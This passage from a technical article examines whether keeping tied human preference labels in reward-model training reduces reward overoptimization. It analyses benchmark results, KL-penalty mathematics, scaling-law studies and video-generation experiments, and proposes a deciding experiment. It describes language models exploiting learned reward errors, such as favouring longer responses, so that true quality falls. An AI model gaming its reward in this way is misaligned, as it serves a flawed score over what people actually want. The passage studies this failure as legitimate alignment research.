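The second requirement makes sense for reinforcement learning, since a model trained against a reward model that fails it can gain more reward by switching from violet to red than by avoiding a mistake. But passing doesn't show that the reward model is calibrated. Even with a score of 1.0 for brown, Bradley–Terry would still predict that 82% of people prefer red to violet as an answer. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave the test result unchanged but raise that prediction to nearly 100%.

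Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 models. The table shows some of their 2025 results, which predate the current generation of models. The judges are language models that rate each answer, and the other models are reward models that output a score.

| Model | Type | Ties | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | Judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Judge | 90.1 | 82.1 |
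| Malik and colleagues' own, Llama 3.1 70B | Reward model | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Reward model | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | Reward model | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average score came well behind the leaders on Ties, so doing well elsewhere didn't guarantee a good result here. Neither judges nor reward models had a consistent advantage. With only 102 prompts, the gap of about two points between the best judge and the best of the team's own reward models could easily be luck.

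That reward model's score is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that reward models need ties in their training data. The team trained it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on pairs that all had winners, and it still scored 88.3. An 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 76.4 when it started from Llama's instruction-tuned version, but one that started from the base version scored only 54.1. Much of the ability to treat red and green alike seems to come from the model that developers start with.

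The training data and learning rate also affected scores. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B scored 62.4 after training on one preference dataset and 56.0 on another, but 87.6 on the two combined. At the highest learning rate the team tried, one model's score fell from 40.3 after one pass through the data to 31.1 after three, whereas more passes helped at lower rates. The average over all the parts also fell at the high rate, so the problem wasn't confined to equal answers.

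The questions in Ties are unusually simple. Anyone who knows that green is in the rainbow can tell that it is a correct answer. An annotator who ties two essays is judging something much harder to define, so a reward model could do well on Ties without predicting which essays people will find equal.

### Judges that give equal ratings

A judge that gives whole-number ratings can pass the second requirement easily. If it rates every correct colour 10 and every wrong one 9, the correct answers have no spread, so a gap of one point is enough. Malik and colleagues found that judges rating answers from 1 to 10 often gave several candidates the same number. In the other parts of the benchmark, where only one of four answers is correct, Malik and colleagues gave a judge half credit for a two-way tie at the top and a quarter for a four-way tie.

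A model can give two answers the same score when people see a difference between them. In the translation data of Deutsch and colleagues, GPT-4 tied 70% of English–German pairs, while human experts tied 53%. Even if GPT-4's ties included every expert tie, the experts would have found a difference in about a quarter of them. Deutsch and colleagues measure this agreement with precision, the share of a metric's ties that are also human ties, and recall, the share of human ties that are also ties under the metric. A coarse scale tends to raise recall and lower precision.

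People's ratings have the same weakness. As in HelpSteer2, the annotators who rated videos for Liu and colleagues could still prefer one of two videos they had scored the same. A reward model trained on their comparisons also outperformed one trained on their scores at every dataset size the team tried.

Few later studies have followed up on the Ties questions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes them in its evaluation, but three other papers from the same year leave them out:

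- *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) excludes them because their scoring works differently. Its judges give whole-number ratings, and it averages several ratings of the same answer. Averaging will break many exact ties, whether or not the answers differ in quality.
- *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes them as unsuited to its format of one correct answer and three wrong ones, which leaves 1,763 of the 1,865 prompts.
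- *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) excludes them even though its subject is calibration. It converts the scores of four responses into the probability that each is best, by dividing e raised to its score by the sum for all four. It then compares those probabilities with the one correct answer.

The last method has no natural way to handle the rainbow question. If a model scores all seven colours equally and far above any wrong answer, each gets about a 14% chance of being best, but the question has no single best answer to compare that with. On the remaining questions, *Calibrated Preference Learning* finds that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate. Whether those models are also calibrated on equally good answers remains untested.

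## Whether discarding ties worsens overoptimization

A difference in reward between two equally good answers does no harm until a developer optimizes against it. The argument that discarding ties worsens overoptimization has four steps, and only one has much direct evidence.

- Without ties in its training data, a reward model gives equally good responses different scores. Chen and colleagues measured this for translations, and the video experiments of Liu and colleagues point the same way.
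- The language model learns to favour whichever of the equal responses scores higher. This follows from the formula for the optimum.
- The language model moves away from the starting model without getting better. Nobody has measured how much of the movement in a real training run is of this kind.
- It also loses variety, because it settles on a few of many good answers. Nobody has traced a loss of variety to missing ties.

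### Sixteen equally good answers

Suppose a language model writes sixteen equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest score will be on average 1.77 above the mean, so picking that answer raises the learned reward without improving true quality.

Picking the best of n also has a cost in KL divergence:

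log n − (n − 1)/n.

For sixteen answers, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

Halving the errors halves the false gain to 0.88, but the KL divergence is still 1.84 because the choice depends only on the order of the scores. With this method, smaller errors help only when the answers also differ in quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, picking the highest-scoring of sixteen answers raises it by 1.25 when the errors have the same standard deviation and by 1.58 when they have half that.

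Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does respond to the size of the gaps between scores. The table shows the result of training to the optimum, with β at 0.1, on a prompt with sixteen possible answers. The answers are equally good and initially equally likely, and their scores are spaced as sixteen random draws typically are.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Rise in learned reward | KL divergence | Probability of the top-scoring answer |
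|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 2.72 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 2.34 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 24% |

True quality is the same in every row, so with no errors each answer would keep its original probability of about 6%. Halving the false gaps still leaves one answer with most of the probability, so ties would have to shrink them by more than that to make much difference at this β.

### How true quality rises and falls

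Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models. The team then optimized against each small model and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found

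gold gain from best-of-n = d(a − bd)

gold gain from reinforcement learning = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gold score first rises and then falls. For best-of-n it peaks at d = a/2b. If dropping ties worsens overoptimization, it should lower a or raise b.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for overoptimization also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still declined, so suppressing one spurious feature may not be enough to prevent overoptimization.

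These curves can't show the effect of ties, because in the 2022 experiments the response with the higher gold-model score always counted as the winner, however small the difference.

Random errors of the kind in the sixteen-answer example also can't explain the fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if true quality and error both follow bell curves, the share of any rise in learned reward that is real equals

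variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

This share is always positive, so such errors slow the improvement without reversing it. Only a different kind of error can cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example in a model small enough to solve exactly. When the learned reward overrated some rare, bad outputs, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 as optimization grew stronger. True reward fell from the start when the overrated output was a common bad one.

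A tie between two good answers does not directly correct the score of a bad one, so discarding ties is more likely to waste optimization than to cause a collapse. The exception is when the reward model scores equally good answers differently because of a spurious feature, such as length, which the language model can then exaggerate until quality suffers. RRM, Crome and tie training all target this case.

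More recent work covers the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, with or without noise in the labels.

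The median tie rate on chatbot leaderboards is 11.4%. If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, removing that share of 300,000 comparisons lowers the gain by only about 0.5%. Dropping ties can therefore matter much only if ties contain information that the clear pairs lack. Aouad and colleagues didn't test whether they do, since they broke exact ties at random.

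### Gaps without a limit

Training on pairs with a clear preference can widen the reward gap between the two responses without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two responses, A and B, where everyone prefers A. The Bradley–Terry model fits this preference best when the gap is infinite, and the optimal language model then never produces B, however large the weight β on the KL penalty.

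A small sample can make a preference look unanimous when it isn't. If 80% of people prefer A, three voters will all choose A 51% of the time. With one vote per pair, every pair looks unanimous. In practice, training stops before a separate reward model reaches the infinite reward gap that would fit unanimous votes exactly, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting protects RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

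Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared one. In the form that the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives, the loss is

(Δ − ½)²,

so the gap in implicit reward on a clear pair now has a finite target of ½. With β at 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by 148. Ties fit easily into this loss. Counting one as half a win for each side gives

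½(Δ − ½)² + ½(Δ + ½)² = Δ² + ¼,

which is lowest at a gap of zero.

Under Bradley–Terry, ties can also limit the gaps on clear pairs, but only through features the pairs share. Suppose a reward model looks at nothing but length, the longer response wins every clear pair, and the difference in length is the same in every pair. Clear pairs alone would increase the weight on length forever. If a share t of the data are ties and they count as half-wins, training settles where

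σ(Δ) = 1 − t/2.

If each tie is counted as half a win for each response, the reward gap stops growing at 2.94 when 10% of labels are ties and the rest favor the same response, and at 1.95 when 25% are ties. The gap can still grow without limit for a clear pair that shares no features with any tied pair. Tie-aware likelihoods don't change this, because their loss on a clear win also keeps falling as the gap widens.

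Giving every pair in the data a finite target doesn't keep the language model close to its starting point. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that IPO can meet its targets exactly while the KL divergence grows without limit. The loss fixes only the odds between responses that people compared, so the language model can shift nearly all its probability to a response missing from the data. Ties have the same weakness, because a language model could keep two good poems equally likely while making both extremely unlikely.

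*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an exponential fall in gold reward from errors in the learned reward gaps, and concludes that reward models must learn the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Its description of Bradley–Terry as capturing only the order of responses is nearly right with one vote per pair, but too strong when many people vote on each pair. Recording ties is an easy way to collect evidence about strength.

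### Softening labels during training

Developers can get something like ties without asking anyone for them. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) starts with an example in which option 1 has a true reward of 1 and options 2 and 3 have true rewards of zero. People compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. There is a 27% chance that the person making that single comparison prefers option 3. If that happens, Bradley–Terry gives option 3 an infinitely higher reward than option 1, and a language model trained on that reward always chooses option 3, despite its true reward of zero.

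Their method updates the labels as well as the model. After each pass through the data,

new label = (1 − u) × old label + u × σ(Δ),

where u sets how fast the labels change. With u at 0.7, which the team used for language models, a recorded win that the model gives a 60% chance becomes a label of 0.72. If the model gives it a 20% chance, the label becomes 0.44, so the recorded loser is now slightly favoured.

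In the simple setting, pairs with many votes keep their labels long enough for the model to learn the right gap, while the labels of rarely compared pairs drift to 0.5. This result depends on stopping training in time. In the idealized version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, training settles only at a label of 0.5 and a gap of zero, so enough training would turn every pair into a tie.

Another test used a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 125 million to 3 billion. With ordinary training, the language model's gold score fell after a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning, but with softened labels it kept rising.

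This is good evidence that labels nearer 0.5 can reduce overoptimization, but weak evidence for keeping recorded ties, because the labels can be softened without them. A label of 0.5 here means that there is too little data to tell which response is better, and the true gap between the two could be large.

### Ties between videos that pass

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole argument most closely, using video. Annotators passed or failed single videos on criteria such as whether bodies looked deformed. The team treated a pass and a failure as a clear pair, and two passes as a tie. For the reward model that included ties, they used 350,000 clear pairs and 150,000 ties, and applied the half-win loss to the ties.

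The team then trained a video generator against each reward model. The table shows the generator's scores on human fidelity, an automatic measure of how realistic the people look, and on motion quality, as rated by the video reward model of Liu and colleagues.

| Reward model's training data | Reward model's accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
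| Clear pairs only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Clear pairs and tied passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| Clear pairs, tied passes and tied failures | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |

The reward models were almost equally accurate, yet adding tied passes roughly doubled the improvement in human fidelity. A second reward model design showed a smaller gain, from 0.867 to 0.886. More data can't be the whole explanation, because adding another 150,000 pairs of failures removed the benefit. Two failed videos can be bad to very different degrees, so calling them equal gives the reward model wrong information. (That version also used a different loss, which may have contributed.)

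Lian and colleagues attribute the gain to less overoptimization. They trained their generator with a method that scores a group of videos, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If a group of eight contains four failures that score 0 and four passes that score 3, 3, 3 and 7, training reinforces the last pass five times as strongly as each of the others. If all four passes score 4, it reinforces them equally. The team found that ties reduced the advantage of the top-scoring videos.

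Dividing by the standard deviation also limits how much ties can help. When all the videos in a group are equally good, scoring errors of 0.1 have the same effect as errors of 1, because the method rescales both. Ties therefore help only if they make the scores exactly equal or if the group also contains bad videos.

Shrinking every gap doesn't solve the problem either. Adding a penalty that trained the reward model to act as a pass–fail classifier reduced the average gap between passes and failures from 3.72 to 2.97, but the generator's motion score fell from 0.33 to 0.12.

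These results favour keeping ties, but they cover only the end of training, after at most 500 steps. A reward model could produce a better final generator by giving it a more useful training signal, even if the reward model is no harder to exploit. Telling whether the gain came from less exploitation or a better signal would require measuring the true and learned rewards at many points during training. The quality measures were also automatic, and about 80% of the gain in human fidelity came from one of its three components, which concerns people's identity.

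### Less variety among good answers

In the rainbow example, a reward model scored red 5.0, green 4.5 and violet 3.5. If a language model starts out equally likely to name each colour, training to the optimum with β at 0.1 makes it 148 times as likely to output red as green, and it will output red more than 99% of the time.

Less variety in a model's answers doesn't hurt someone who asks only once, but it does hurt a writer who wants twenty different opening lines, or thousands of people who ask for a story and get nearly the same one. For this reason, Malik and colleagues included how much the rewards for correct answers vary in the score for the Ties questions.

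If the reward model learns a tie perfectly, training preserves the starting model's proportions between the tied responses, as the formula from Chen and colleagues implies, so any imbalance between them remains. If the starting model outputs red 90% of the time, a tie between red and green won't make green more common.

### Are ties just a stronger KL penalty?

Even if most of this is right, a developer could still reasonably drop ties. If their main effect is to hold the language model near its starting point, raising β or stopping early can do the same at no labelling cost. Limiting the gaps directly also takes little extra effort. *RePO* (2025) describes gaps that keep growing during preference training as a form of overoptimization and controls them with a cutoff, and in *Reward Lightning* a limit on wide gaps improved accuracy far more than the tie-aware loss did. A developer can also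 collect new comparisons from the trained model and repeat the process. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this narrows the difference between learned and gold reward over successive rounds.

The main reply is that a KL penalty weakens the effect of real reward gaps as well as false ones. Suppose a reward model correctly scores one answer 1 point above another, and wrongly scores a third 0.3 points above an equally good fourth. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer by about 22,000 in the first pair and 20 in the second. Raising β to 0.3 cuts these figures to 28 and 2.7. If ties instead shrank the false gap to 0.1, the second figure would also fall to 2.7, but the first would stay at 22,000. A tie also stops affecting training once the two scores match, as Moya and colleagues point out, so it doesn't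 keep holding back changes that improve quality.

Experiments give this reply some support. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It changed how far the language model moved, but not the gold score it reached at a given KL divergence. If including ties only strengthened the penalty, it shouldn't change that relationship either. Yet the tie-aware versions of DPO performed better than ordinary DPO at the same KL divergence.

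The comparison is far from conclusive. The result about the penalty comes from one set-up, and the team warned that it might be sensitive to training settings. In their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues used the same metric to choose the training pairs and evaluate the results. Their experiments therefore show that including ties can give better results at a given KL divergence, but not that it protects against a misleading reward.

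### An experiment that would decide it

No published experiment appears to vary only the treatment of ties and track true reward against learned reward as optimization increases. Liu, Ge and Zhu compared learned gaps with a known true reward in their simulation but didn't optimize against them. Guo and colleagues left reward models to future work.

The set-up of Aouad and colleagues would need few changes. A gold model would score the responses, and a simulated judge would declare ties, following Davidson's model in one run and Rao–Kupper in another. Every reward model would train on the same clear pairs, with one of these additions:

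- nothing, which is the same as dropping ties
- the ties, with winners chosen by coin flip
- the ties, as half-wins
- the ties, with a tie-aware likelihood
- as many extra clear pairs as there were ties, to separate the effect of ties from the effect of more data.

The researchers would optimize against each reward model by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, using several values of β and several random seeds, and plot the gold score against KL divergence. If including ties only restrains optimization, reward models trained with and without them will produce the same curve, and raising β will have the same effect as including ties. If ties make the reward more accurate, the gold score will peak higher or start falling at a larger KL divergence. To test the claim about variety, the researchers would count the distinct answers given to questions that have many good ones.

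Simulated ties are less noisy than human ones because the judge always has access to the true gap between the two responses. A second run should use ties that people recorded, and people should also judge the trained models at a few levels of KL divergence. If keeping ties reduced overoptimization when the ties were simulated but not when people recorded them, the likely cause of the difference would be the quality of the tie labels.
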